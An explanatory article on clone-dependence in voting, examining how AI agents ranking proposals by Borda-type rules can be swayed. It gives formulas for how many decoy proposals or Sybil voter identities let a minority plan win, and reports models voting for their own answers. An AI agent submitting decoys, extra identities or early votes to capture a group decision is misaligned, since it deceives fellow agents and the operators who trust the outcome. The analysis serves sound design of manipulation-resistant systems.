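# Independence of Clones in Voting by AI Agents: Duplicate Proposals, Duplicate Voters and the Borda Count

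## What is a clone in a vote, and what can an AI agent copy?

Some voting rules are independent of clones, which means that adding a near-duplicate of an existing candidate to the ballot cannot change the result in any way that matters. Tideman introduced this property in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (1987) with human candidates in mind. It also matters for votes among AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that plan and act over several steps. Groups of agents sometimes choose between proposals by ranking them, and an agent can write a near-duplicate of its own proposal in seconds.

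Suppose five agents have to decide how to move a company's customer records to a new database. Plan A moves everything over one weekend, and plan B moves the records in batches over a month. Three agents prefer A and two prefer B, so A wins. Now suppose the agent that wrote B submits a second version before the vote, B′, which is plan B with a pointless extra week at the end. All five agents see that B′ is slightly worse than B and rank it directly below B. No agent has changed its ranking of A against B, but B now wins under the Borda count, a common way of adding up rankings.

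An option is anything that voters can rank and that can win. The options here are plans, but in other votes they could be answers, drafts or human candidates. A ballot is one voter's ranking of the options from best to worst, and a profile is all the ballots in one vote. After B′ is added, the profile has three ballots that rank the options A, B, B′ and two that rank them B, B′, A.

A head-to-head majority vote compares two options and ignores the rest. Three agents rank A above B and two rank B above A, so A beats B by three to two, and A beats B′ by the same margin. An option that beats every other option head-to-head is called the Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in the 18th century that a voting rule should elect it. Some profiles have no Condorcet winner, because majorities can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. In this profile, A is the Condorcet winner with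 or without B′ on the ballot.

The Borda count, which takes its name from Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, uses positions instead. With m options, a ballot gives m − 1 points to its first choice, m − 2 to its second and so on down to 0 for its last, and the highest total wins. Put another way, an option earns one point for every option below it on every ballot. With only A and B to rank, A wins by 3 points to 2. With B′ added, the tally looks like this:

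| Plan | Three ballots: A, B, B′ | Two ballots: B, B′, A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 7 |
| B′ | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

B wins by 7 points to 6, because B′ gives B an extra point on every ballot and gives A one on only three.

### Clone sets and the two conditions

B and B′ form a clone set. Tideman defines a clone set as two or more options, but not all the options on the ballot, such that no voter ranks an outside option between two members of the set or level with any of them. Voters may disagree about the order within the set and about where the set ranks against the other options. Here, three of the five agents put the pair at the bottom and two put it at the top.

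A rule is independent of clones if it meets two conditions whenever the ballot contains a clone set. Tideman stated these conditions for removing a clone from the ballot, which is equivalent to stating them for adding one.

- An option outside the clone set wins if and only if it also wins after somebody strikes off one of the clones.
- The clone set as a whole keeps its fate: one of its members wins if and only if one of the remaining members wins after the strike.

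Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, put the same two conditions into symbols. Write O for the set of options, V(O) for the winner or tied winners, C for the clone set, x for one clone in it and z for any option outside it. Then for every profile:

z ∈ V(O) ⇔ z ∈ V(O∖{x})

C ∩ V(O) ≠ ∅ ⇔ (C∖{x}) ∩ V(O∖{x}) ≠ ∅

The Borda count breaks both conditions in the database example, since A stops winning and a member of the B family wins instead. It can also break only one of them. Suppose nine agents rank three plans: six submit A, C, B, one submits C, A, B, and two submit C, B, A. A wins the Borda count with 13 points against 12 for C and 2 for B. If an agent adds a copy of B that everyone ranks just below B, C wins by 21 points to 20 for A. The B family loses both times, but an agent that favoured C would have had good reason to copy B, even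 though B was another agent's plan and had no real chance of winning.

Neither condition settles which member of the clone set should win. If B would have won alone, a rule that elects B′ instead still passes. The agent that wrote both versions may not mind. In *Cloning in Elections*, Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2014) treat a manipulation as successful if any clone of the preferred candidate wins. They think this is natural when the clones represent one company or one party, and less so when the clone is an independent person recruited to run on a similar platform.

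Zavist and Tideman justify independence of clones by treating each option as a point in a space of attributes, such as cost, speed and risk. If all voters see two options at the same point, no voter has a reason to rank a third option between them. A good rule, they argue, should choose a point on its merits, regardless of how many options share it. Circular majorities rule out the stricter requirement that removing a losing option should never change the winner. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the rule elects A. Removing B then leaves a two-way contest that C wins. The same problem arises whichever option the rule elects. Independence of clones is a weaker requirement that some practical rules meet.

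Two proposals are clones if no voter ranks another proposal between them. This definition depends only on the ballots, so plans by agents that never communicated can be clones. Even almost identical texts are not clones if one voter ranks another proposal between them. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, considers perfect clones unlikely in any large political election, because some of the many voters will have unconventional preferences. They should be more likely in a vote among five agents, where only five voters have to rank the two proposals next to each other.

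Copying an option can help or hurt it, depending on the voting rule. When Tideman was 12, his classmates nominated him for school treasurer against a girl named Michelle. After a quick calculation, he nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. The class used plurality, under which each voter names one candidate and the most votes win, so the two similar candidates split their support. Tideman later asks the reader to suppose that Michelle's voters all ranked Charlotte second and Charlotte's all ranked Michelle second. The two girls would then be clones, and without Charlotte on the ballot Michelle would have won by 23 votes to 13. So under plurality it helps to copy a rival, while under the Borda count, as Tideman points out, a candidate gains from a copy that every voter ranks immediately below the original.

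### Copying the option and copying the voter

The agent behind plan B could also have won by adding voters. Suppose it leaves the ballot at two plans and registers two extra voters that it controls, both of which rank B first. B then has four of the seven votes and A has three. Independence of clones does not apply here, because the ballot still holds the same two options and contains no clone set. With two options, the Borda count and the best-known clone-proof rules (rules that satisfy independence of clones) all reduce to simple majority, so they all elect B.

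A principal is a person, an organisation or an independent agent entitled to one vote. A Sybil identity is an extra voter identity controlled by a principal that already has one. The name comes from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which is about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers deal with each other directly. Such networks often use redundancy to guard against faulty or hostile machines, and that protection fails if one machine can pose as many.

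Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to AI agents in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government. They describe a single agent that presents itself as many distinct parties, for example by registering repeatedly with a service that issues identities. It can then saturate any process that treats the number of agents as a signal. A vote is such a process. Reid and colleagues also include cases in which an agent compromises other agents and makes them act on its behalf. Hijacked voters do the same kind of damage, but they already had votes, so they are not Sybil identities in the sense of extra ones.

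Duplication can also occur without a cloned option or a false voter. An orchestrator (the program that hands out work to a group of agents) can send one source document to several agents. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) describes how a single source can then come back as summaries, translations or rewordings that appear unrelated. Five voters with five separate principals may all be repeating one document, even if every agent passed it on honestly. In that case, their five opinions carry less evidence than they seem to.

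Both schemes for plan B end in capture, meaning that an option wins that would have lost with one copy of each proposal and one vote per principal. We can test for capture by removing the duplicate proposals and extra voters and running the same rule again. In the database vote, A then beats B by three votes to two, so B's victory is a capture whether it came through B′ or through the two added voters. If B had been ahead without the copies, it would have won anyway, and its victory would not have been a capture.

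A result can be a capture whichever option is better, and the weekend move might well be the worse plan. Capture also doesn't require bad intent, since two agents that independently draft nearly the same proposal can change the result of a Borda count by accident. Copying one option can also benefit another, so if Michelle and Charlotte were clones, Tideman's election as treasurer was a capture too.

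### Why copies cost an AI agent so little

Elkind and colleagues concede that cloning can look impractical in human elections, because it may be very difficult or impossible to recruit a new candidate similar enough to an existing one. One of the two settings they say their model fits is a society of software agents voting on a joint plan, an idea they take from Ephrati and Rosenschein (1997). These agents can easily produce minor variations of a plan or its steps.

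Language models have made those variations even cheaper to produce. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects estimates of how fast the price of a given level of model performance has been falling. They range from about threefold a year on one mathematics benchmark to as much as a thousandfold, depending on the method and the performance level. The estimates vary too widely to support a precise figure, but even at the slowest rate, rewording a proposal soon costs almost nothing.

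An agent also has some control over how voters rank its clones, which a campaign manager lacks. Elkind and colleagues assume that clones are practically indistinguishable, so each voter orders them at random and the manipulator cannot be sure which one will come out ahead. An agent writing its own copy can add a small, visible flaw, such as the extra week in B′. This makes the copy a decoy, a clone that voters rank just below the original because it is slightly worse.

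Extra voters are easy to create for a different reason. An operator can start another instance of an agent on demand, which is impossible with a person. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, says that the marginal cost of a new agent identity is near zero and that an adversary can start thousands of agents with a program. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) makes the same point about cost and adds that no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct entities.

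In early 2026, one person could easily create many voters on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. *Hacking Moltbook*, a security review of the site by Wiz, reports that its 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, roughly 88 agents per person. Anyone could register millions more with a simple loop. Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, told Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, that he could register a million agents in minutes. The site could not tell whether an account belonged to an AI, so even a script with no model behind it could act as an extra voter. These figures are not evidence that anyone used spare accounts to swing a vote, and many owners may have had innocent reasons for running several agents.

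What an agent can copy depends on who runs the vote. Reid and colleagues associate Sybil attacks mainly with open environments, where no central authority issues identities. Inside a single organisation, the operator normally starts the agents and fixes the list of voters, so an agent that only writes proposals may be unable to add voters. It can still submit a second proposal unless the operator limits it to one.

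## How do copies of a proposal win a Borda count?

In the database vote, adding the decoy B′ gave B five more points and A only three more, which overturned A's one-point lead.

The same thing happens in larger votes. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with 100 voters, of whom 62 prefer A to B and 38 prefer B to A. A wins by 62 points to 38. When a clone that everyone ranks just below B is added to the ballot, B wins by 138 points to A's 124, although A would still win a head-to-head vote by 24 votes.

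Dummett (1998), in *The Borda count and agenda manipulation*, calls adding copies the classical example of changing a Borda result by changing the list of options. He traces the effect to the assumption that every step down a ranking is the same size. An agent that ranks B, B′, A may regard B and B′ as practically the same plan, but adding B′ moves A from one step below B to two steps below it on that ballot. Dummett describes this as penalising A for being dissimilar.

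### How many decoys does it take?

Let n be the number of ballots, S(x) the Borda score of option x before any copying, and N(b,x) the number of ballots that rank b above x. Suppose the agent that proposed b adds Q decoys, and every voter ranks all of them directly below b.

- On each of the n ballots, b stands above all Q decoys, so its score rises to S(b) + Q·n.
- A rival x stands above the decoys only where it stands above b, which is on n − N(b,x) ballots. Its score rises to S(x) + Q·(n − N(b,x)).

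So b finishes ahead of x when S(b) + Q·n > S(x) + Q·(n − N(b,x)), which simplifies to:

Q·N(b,x) > S(x) − S(b)

Each decoy closes the gap between b and x by one point for every ballot that ranks b above x. No decoy can win, because every ballot ranks b above it. If the inequality holds for every rival x, b wins outright.

Chevaleyre, Lang and colleagues prove the same formula in *New Candidates Welcome!* (2018), with ≥ in place of > because they count a tie for first place as a win. Their paper is about options that arrive after people have voted, not about manipulation. They ask which of the original options can still win, for example when a new time slot opens up while a group is choosing a meeting date.

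They also show that a newcomer helps b most when voters rank it directly below b. If the newcomer starts above b, moving it to just below b gives b a point, and no other option gains more. If it starts further down, moving it up to just below b takes a point from every option it passes and leaves b's score unchanged. So no set of Q new proposals can help b more than Q decoys.

The formula is simpler when there are only two original options. A's margin over B is the number of A's supporters times the number of A's versions (the original proposal plus its decoys), minus the same product for B. In the database vote, that is 3 × 1 − 2 × 2 = −1, so B wins by one point. If the other side has no decoys, a plan with the support of 40% of the voters needs one decoy to win, a plan with 25% needs three, and a plan with 10% needs nine. A plan with a single supporter among 100 voters needs 99 decoys,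 but the voters would then have to rank 101 plans, and somebody would probably notice the duplicates.

The agent behind A can also submit one decoy. A then wins by 3 × 2 − 2 × 2 = 2 points, and B needs four versions to retake the lead. If both sides submit the same number of versions, the majority's proposal wins, but the voters have to read many pointless proposals. An agent that could also add voters would raise the other factor in its side's product, the number of voters.

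### When copying cannot work

Decoys don't help b against a rival x that every voter ranks above b, because N(b,x) is then zero. In the previous section's nine-agent vote, all nine agents ranked C above B, so decoys of B could not have made B win. C trailed A by one point, and three agents ranked C above A, so a single decoy of C would have made C win.

Elkind and colleagues prove that this is the only obstacle. Cloning can make a losing option win a Borda count, or tie for first place, exactly when no single rival is above it on every ballot. Decoys prove one half of the result. For the other half, suppose that a is above c on every ballot and somebody copies a third option, z. There are three possibilities on each ballot:

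- If z is above both a and c, neither gains anything.
- If z is between them, a gains and c does not.
- If z is below both, they gain equally.

So a's lead never shrinks. Copying a or c doesn't help either, since every version of a stays above every version of c.

This is a very weak safeguard when the agents that write proposals also vote. An agent that ranks its own plan first supplies the one ballot it needs. In a vote among five agents between two plans, an agent whose plan has no other supporters can win by adding four decoys.

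The result depends on an assumption about who decides the order of the clones. Elkind and colleagues call a manipulation q-successful if one of the preferred option's clones wins with probability at least q when voters order the clones at random. A 1-successful manipulation works however the voters order the clones, while a 0⁺-successful one works for at least one ordering, as if the manipulator dictated the order. Their theorem about the Borda count concerns 0⁺-successful manipulation, so it fits an agent that writes decoys.

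They also consider three models of what copies cost. In the simplest, copies are free. In the unit-cost model, every copy has the same price, and a manipulator that controls the order cannot succeed with fewer copies than the number of decoys in the formula above. In the general model, the price depends on which option the manipulator copies and how many copies of it already exist. Finding the cheapest successful plan is then NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every large case. The problem stays NP-hard even if each copy either costs nothing, costs one unit or is impossible to make.

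That difficulty comes from having to choose which of several options to copy when some are off limits, so it doesn't protect against an agent that can easily write decoys of its own plan. Such an agent only needs to estimate how the others will vote, and it can add a few extra decoys in case the estimate is wrong.

### Exact copies

Exact copies are less reliable than decoys because voters have no reason to agree on which one is best. Suppose an agent adds t exact copies of b, and each voter orders the versions at random. The versions share the places in their block, so the average version gains t/2 points per ballot, or n·t/2 over n ballots. A rival x gains t points on every ballot where it is above b, for a total of t·(n − N(b,x)). The average version therefore gains on x only if N(b,x) is more than n/2, which means b must already beat x head-to-head.

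In the database vote, B loses to A head-to-head. Adding an exact copy of B gives A three more points and each version of B an average of 2.5. If the five agents order the two versions at random, a version of B wins outright only when all five prefer the same one, which has a 1 in 16 chance. The chance of a tie for first place is 5 in 16. If the added version is a decoy instead of an exact copy, B always wins.

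In the 100-voter example, an exact copy is practically useless. At least 87 voters would have to prefer the same version, and the chance of that is less than one in a trillion.

Exact copies do work for an option that beats the Borda winner head-to-head. Suppose ten agents rank three plans: six submit B, A, C and four submit A, C, B. B beats A by six votes to four, but A wins the Borda count with 14 points to B's 12. Adding three exact copies of B gives A 26 points and the four versions of B an average of 27. At least one version must score 27 or more, so a version of B wins however the agents order them. This is still a capture as defined earlier, even though a majority preferred B to A before the copies were added.

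Each copy of b also helps any rival that beats b head-to-head, so more copies are not always better. Elkind and colleagues show that guaranteeing a win may require stopping before such a rival catches up.

The average is a poor guide, however, when there are many copies and few voters. Suppose the agent behind B submits ten identical versions of its plan to the same five agents. Each version has about an 18% chance of outscoring A, but at least one will do so more than 85% of the time, because with only five voters some version is likely to place well by chance on most ballots. These chance differences average out in larger votes. With 100 voters split 62 to 38, it would take tens of thousands of copies before we could expect one to outscore A.

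All of this assumes that voters order identical texts independently and at random, which AI voters might not do. If every agent ranks identical proposals in the order they appear on the ballot, the first one listed ranks above the others on every ballot, and the others act as decoys even though they have no visible flaw.

### Copying a third proposal

An agent can also change the result between two plans, b and x, by copying a third plan, z. Each copy of z gives b a point on every ballot that ranks b above z, and gives x a point on every ballot that ranks x above z. So each copy changes b's lead over x by N(b,z) − N(x,z). The order of the copies doesn't affect this change, because b and x are both outside the block.

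Elkind and colleagues give an example with four voters. Three rank the options a, c, b, d, and one ranks them d, c, b, a. Option a wins with 9 points to 8 for c. All four voters rank c above b, but only three rank a above b, so each extra copy of b adds four points to c's score and three to a's. With two extra copies, c wins by 16 points to 15, however the voters order the three versions of b. Adding exact copies of c instead could not guarantee that c or one of its copies wins, because three of the four voters prefer a to c.

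The nine-agent vote worked the same way. All nine agents ranked C above B, but only seven ranked A above B, so a copy of B gained C two points on A. To use this method, an agent needs a plan to copy that most voters rank somewhat below its own and, if possible, above its main rival. That plan may be someone else's, in which case a check that looks only for agents submitting several versions of their own proposal would miss the manipulation.

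It also makes decoys easier to produce in bulk. Once an agent has written one decoy that everybody ranks just below its plan, it can make exact copies of the decoy. The order in which voters rank the copies doesn't matter, since all of them are still below the plan. Elkind and colleagues point out that if such an option, which they call an "inferior clone", is already on the ballot, adding enough copies of it guarantees that the option above it wins, provided that no rival is above that option on every ballot.

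### Do other ways of scoring positions behave differently?

The Borda count is one of many positional rules, which give a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot. Under these rules, the effect of a decoy depends on the difference in points between each place and the next.

Go back to two original options, with a share p of the voters supporting B and the rest supporting A. Write w₁ for the points for first place, w₂ for second place and so on. Q decoys push A from second place to place Q + 2 on the ballots of B's supporters. On the ballots of A's supporters, B stays second and the decoys fall in below it. B therefore wins when:

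p·(w₁ − w₍Q+2₎) > (1 − p)·(w₁ − w₂)

The left side is B's advantage over A among B's supporters, which decoys can increase. The right side is A's advantage over B among A's supporters. The next table gives the share of voters that B's supporters must exceed for B to win under each of four rules. A zero means one supporter is enough.

| Rule | Points by place | No decoys | One decoy | Three decoys | No limit on decoys |
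|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1, then 0 for the rest | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Nauru's rule | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … | 1/2 | 3/7 | 5/13 | 1/3 |
| Borda | equal steps down to 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 0 |
| Veto | 1 for every place except last | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule with points of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on comes from Nauru, a Pacific island state. *Social Choice in the South Seas* (Reilly, 2002) reports that Nauru has elected its parliament this way since 1971, and that people there call it the Dowdall system, after the Secretary for Justice who proposed it. The large drop from first to second place limits the effect of decoys. Each of A's supporters gives A a full point and B half a point, however many decoys there are. Decoys can only reduce the half point that A receives from each of B's supporters. So if B has a third of the voters or fewer, it cannot win with any number of decoys.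 In the database vote, one decoy leaves A ahead, two produce a tie, and B needs three to win. With more than two original options, the threshold will depend on where voters place the others.

Under veto, the option with the fewest last places wins, and one decoy takes every last place that B would have had. Exact copies are nearly as effective. If r voters rank B last, at least one of r + 1 identical versions is last on no ballot, so it at least ties for first place.

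Plurality counts only first places, and a decoy never gets any, so adding one has no effect. Exact copies of a proposal split its votes, so the natural strategy is to copy the rival, as Tideman did when he nominated Charlotte. Suppose ten identical versions of plan A are on the ballot and its three supporters each pick one at random. There is a 72% chance that they all pick different versions, and then B wins with two votes because no version of A has more than one.

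More generally, Elkind and colleagues show that if an option has at least one first-place vote, a manipulator can bring its probability of winning or tying as close to 1 as they like by adding enough copies of the leading rivals. The probability never reaches 1, because the voters might all prefer the same copy.

Berker and colleagues call plurality "clone-negative" and the Borda count "clone-positive", meaning that clones hurt a candidate under plurality and help it under Borda. The second label is roughly right for decoys, but exact copies can also leave a plan further behind.

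*Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) used simulated elections to measure how often each of eight voting rules gave losing candidates a reason to enter or leave the race. Plurality was the most vulnerable to strategic exit, as expected, since similar candidates split the vote under that rule.

### Has anyone done this in a human election?

The best-documented case of similar tactics comes from Kiribati, another Pacific island state. From 1979 until 2002, its members of parliament used a version of the Borda count to choose up to four presidential nominees, and the public then voted on them. Each member ranked four candidates, giving them 4, 3, 2 and 1 points in order.

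Reilly describes the 1991 nominations, drawing on a study by Howard Van Trease. Four groups put forward eight candidates. Two of the groups, which had 28 of the 41 first preferences between them, agreed to support each other's candidates and to give their lower preferences to people who posed no threat. Boanareke Boanareke and Beniamina Tinga received no first preferences but won nominations with 68 and 63 points. Teburoro Tito, the popular leader of the opposition, had ten first preferences but only 53 points, and was not nominated. Boanareke and Tinga then went home to their islands, did not campaign, and together took less than 10% of the public vote.

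The two groups won by coordinating how their members voted, not by cloning, and nothing in Reilly's account suggests that other members ranked the dummy candidates next to the real ones. There were also four places to fill, and the dummies helped by taking places that might have gone to Tito and another party leader. Still, the case shows that politicians in a small body understood how a Borda count treats weak candidates and were willing to exploit it.

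There is less evidence from Nauru. Reilly found no sign of damaging tactical voting there, but also little evidence that it was absent. Roland Kun, a member of Nauru's parliament, has since said that factions run "buffer candidates", who are not expected to win, to lower the totals of their main competitors. This is closer to the use of decoys, but it is one politician's description and does not show that a buffer candidate ever changed a result.

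Dummett thought that the strategic use of decoys was "not greatly to be feared", though he saw their effect as a defect in the Borda count. He proposed two ways of adjusting the scores for how dissimilar voters consider the options. These adjustments often cancel a decoy's effect, but not always, and he doubted whether cancelling it altogether was desirable.

His confidence seems reasonable for elections in which every decoy has to be a person willing to stand. It seems less reasonable for AI systems that rank proposals by Borda points, where a decoy is a few paragraphs of text. Reilly considers manipulation a remote possibility in a national election, because tactical voters would need a lot of information and would have to coordinate, but more than possible in a small committee. A group of five agents is much more like the committee, and a decoy doesn't require the coordination that Kiribati's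 politicians needed, because one agent writes it and the others only have to rank the proposals honestly.

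## Do AI agents decide by Borda-type rules, and has cloning been seen there?

Some groups of AI agents rank proposals and add up the positions, but most published systems choose in simpler ways. No published experiment seems to have let agents clone proposals in a Borda count. The closest real case is public leaderboards of AI models, where researchers have tested what happens when the same model is entered more than once.

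### How groups of agents choose

Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, surveyed 52 systems in which several language models work together. The most common arrangement was for a single agent to decide, under a title such as leader, judge or planner. Most of the others used plurality, which in the survey includes majority voting and unanimous agreement. One system chose the option with the highest calculated payoff, and some made no group decision. As far as Zhao, Wang and Peng knew, every existing system that held a vote used plurality, so the Borda count was hardly in use in 2024.

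They then built a module called GEDI, which offers ten ways of deciding, including the Borda count, and tested it on three sets of multiple-choice exam questions. Groups generally did better than a single agent, sometimes with as few as three agents, though the gain depended heavily on the model. The options in every test came from the exam, so agents could not add duplicates.

Zhao and colleagues also compare voting rules in a table of five criteria, none of which concerns clones. The closest is independence from irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the group's choice between two options never depends on a third. Plurality, the Borda count, instant-runoff voting and ranked pairs all fail it, but of these only instant-runoff voting and ranked pairs are clone-proof. A designer who relied on the table would miss that difference.

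Little had changed by September 2026, when Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) described two main approaches in *When Agents Disagree*. Either the agents vote, by simple majority or a more elaborate rule, or a designated judge decides. They cite recent analyses suggesting that a simple majority provides much of the benefit of having agents debate over several rounds, which may be one reason designers rarely try anything else. Their own test also used a closed list, of 49 possible diagnoses.

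### Who writes the options?

A few systems from 2024 and 2025 do use Borda-type rules, and some of them let agents write the options.

In *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2025) ask one model the same question eight times. Each time, the model ranks several possible answers, and a voting rule then combines the eight rankings. They test instant-runoff voting, the Borda count and "mean reciprocal rank", which is the same as Nauru's rule.

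With LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small open model, ordinary majority voting got 62.5% of answers right on average over six tasks, compared with 64.7% for the Borda count and 65.8% for reciprocal rank. Reciprocal rank was also slightly more accurate than Borda for two other small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. So in these tests, the rule that limits the effect of decoys was no less accurate than Borda.

Three of the six tasks were multiple-choice, and in the other three the model wrote its own answers. For example, when asked which language people use in Cameroon, it listed French, English, Pidgin English, Fulfulde and Hausa. If a list named the same language twice in different words, every answer below the pair would drop a place. Such a duplicate would be accidental, because all eight rankings come from one model with no stake in any of the answers.

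*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) describes MALLM, a framework in which agents discuss a question for three rounds and then each write their own final answer. Under one of MALLM's voting methods, each agent ranks all the final answers, and the answer with the lowest sum of positions wins. This is a Borda count, because with n ballots and m answers, an answer's Borda score is n·m minus its sum of positions.

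MALLM adds up positions separately for each agent's answer. If five agents answer a question with four choices, at least two of them must pick the same choice, and the ballot then lists it twice. Duplicates therefore occur routinely without anyone intending them. An agent that wanted to add a decoy would need another agent's help, because each agent submits only one final answer.

### Duplicating a member of a council

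In a group whose members rank each other's work, duplicating a member adds both an option and a ballot. LLM Council, a small program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a well-known example of such a group. Language Log's *LLM Council* quotes his description, in which several models answer a question and then review and rank each other's answers, before a "Chairman" model produces the final response.

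In Nous' *LLM Council Design Document*, each agent ranks all the anonymised answers, including its own, and the program then calculates an aggregate ranking. If a council calculates this by averaging each answer's positions, the result is the same as a Borda count.

Suppose three models write answers A, B and C. The model that wrote A ranks them A, C, B, the one that wrote B ranks them B, A, C, and the one that wrote C ranks them C, A, B. A wins and B comes last. Now add a second copy of the model that wrote B. The copy writes B′, which every model ranks directly below B, and it votes exactly as the original does.

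| Answer | Original council | B′ added, no extra ballot | Extra ballot, no B′ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| B′ | – | 2 | – | 4 |

Neither the extra answer nor the extra ballot is enough by itself, but together they take B from last place to first.

Some councils ignore each member's opinion of its own answer, as the package described in PyPI's *Multi-LLM council system with peer review and synthesis* does by default. The two copies can still rank each other's answers first, which limits the benefit. If the council averages the positions each answer receives from the other members, A and B tie in this example, at an average position of 5/3. Without the duplicate, A would have averaged 1 and B 2.

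Two things limit the danger. First, the operator chooses the members, so a model cannot add itself to the council, although an operator might list the same model twice or pick two very similar ones. Second, the chairman decides the final answer. In the Nous design it receives all the answers as well as the rankings, so it could overrule a captured vote, but the voting rule does not prevent it from simply accepting the top-ranked answer.

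### Is Lark's Borda count robust to manipulation?

Tanugula, Chintapalli and Chandra (2025), in *Lark*, present a system for decisions that affect several groups, such as where to build infrastructure. A language model writes a set of strategies, simulated stakeholders rank them, and a Borda count combines the rankings. Each stakeholder j has an influence weight w_j, and the weights add up to 1. With k strategies, the score of strategy x is:

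B(x) = Σ w_j · (k − rank of x on j's ballot)

They write that this mechanism "is robust to strategic manipulation", but support the claim only with a citation. Their main experiments compared 14 systems on 30 invented scenarios, with language models as judges, and switched off parts of Lark to see how much each contributed. Replacing the Borda count with simple averaging lowered the score by 2.4 points out of 50. This gives some evidence about the quality of the strategies, but the experiments did not measure resistance to manipulation.

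The claim is wrong as a general statement. If stakeholders with 60% of the influence prefer A to B and the rest prefer B to A, A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. After adding a decoy that every stakeholder ranks just below B, B wins by 1.4 to 1.2. The decoy formula from the previous section still holds if the number of ballots is replaced by the total influence of the stakeholders who rank b above x. Weights can protect a vote against stakeholders who deserve little influence, but they don't limit the effect of a copied option on the result.

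Lark also copies strategies as part of its normal operation. The higher a strategy scores in a round of voting, the more likely Lark is to duplicate it afterwards, and a strategy with an average score has a 50% chance. The language model then adapts each duplicate to suit a particular group of stakeholders or objective. Lark keeps the best k strategies from the old set and the duplicates combined, so an original and its adapted copy can both be on the next ballot.

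These copies are closer to near-clones than to decoys, because the group that a copy targets may well prefer it to the original, and some stakeholders may rank a third strategy between the two. How much the copies distort the vote depends on how often stakeholders still rank a copy next to its original. Fixing the number of places doesn't remove the effect. If a copy replaces a strategy that every stakeholder ranked last, all the other strategies lose the same number of points, and the copy changes the gaps between them just as an extra option would.

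Lark's designers would have a reason to keep the duplication step, because removing it and the adaptation that follows lowered the score by 3.5 points, more than removing any of the other three mechanisms did. Changing the voting rule would be a simpler remedy.

LA-MARRVEL, a system that helps doctors find the gene behind a patient's rare disease, uses a clone-proof rule. Lee, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LA-MARRVEL*, run a language model ten times on the same list of candidate genes and combine the ten rankings by ranked pairs, a rule Tideman devised. They describe it as "clone-independent" and robust to near-duplicate options. In their tests, combining ten rankings beat a single run at every list length they tried, from 10 genes to 500. This supports combining rankings, but it doesn't show that ranked pairs did better than a Borda count would have.

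The system also has little need for a clone-proof rule, because an earlier program supplies the candidates, normally 100 genes, and the language model only ranks them. Lee and colleagues use Borda scores when ranked pairs doesn't settle the order of two genes, so the clone-proof property is not guaranteed in those cases. Theirs is the only one of these systems with a clone-proof rule. MALLM and Lark, in which models do write the options, use Borda-type rules.

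### How do AI voters behave?

Decoys work best when the other voters rank the options honestly, so it matters whether language models vote strategically. In the database vote, the three agents that preferred A could have countered the decoy by ranking B′ above B. If one of them had done so, A and B would have tied on 6 points. If two had, A would have won by 6 points to 5.

Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) have designed a test of this in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* It consists of 600 small elections with five voters and three to five options, under five voting rules including the Borda count. The model is one of the voters and sees its own preferences, the rule and everyone else's ballot. A program works out the result of every ballot the model could cast. In half of the elections, the model could get a better result by voting dishonestly, and in the other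 half it could not. The instructions come in four versions, which ask the model to vote sincerely, remind it that honest voting matters, tell it to get the best winner it can, or give it the role of an expert in voting theory.

The paper reports only baselines, with no results for language models. When a voter could gain from a dishonest ballot, a ballot chosen at random produced a gain 22% of the time across all five rules and 13% of the time under the Borda count, the lowest of the five. The Borda count may still be easy to manipulate for a voter that can calculate. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit of more than 100,000 neural networks, which found that networks learned to manipulate the Borda count comparatively easily and instant-runoff voting with more difficulty.

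The test also keeps the list of options fixed, so it would not show whether a model would add one on its own. But it could include the database vote with B′ already on the ballot, and show whether supporters of A find the right response.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured a simpler kind of behaviour, voting for oneself. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, four models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4) answered graduate-level science questions and then voted for one answer each. When the answers were anonymous, 81.0% of GPT-5's votes went to its own answer. When each answer carried its author's name, this rose to 88.4%. The share of questions that ended in a tie also rose, from 14.1% to 23.2%, as did the share on which the group chose GPT-5's answer, from 29.8% to 40.9%.

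The high rate under anonymity may not reflect favouritism, since a model that has just worked out an answer will often still think it correct when it votes. But the reason for the vote does not affect a Borda count. Enough decoys can make a plan win if its own author ranks it first, and these results suggest that GPT-5, at least, would usually rank its own plan first without any instruction to cheat.

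Tian and colleagues also found that early votes influence later ones. When the models could see the votes already cast, the answer that got the first vote won on 67.8% of questions, compared with 54.1% when votes were hidden. An agent with two identities could exploit this by casting its extra vote early.

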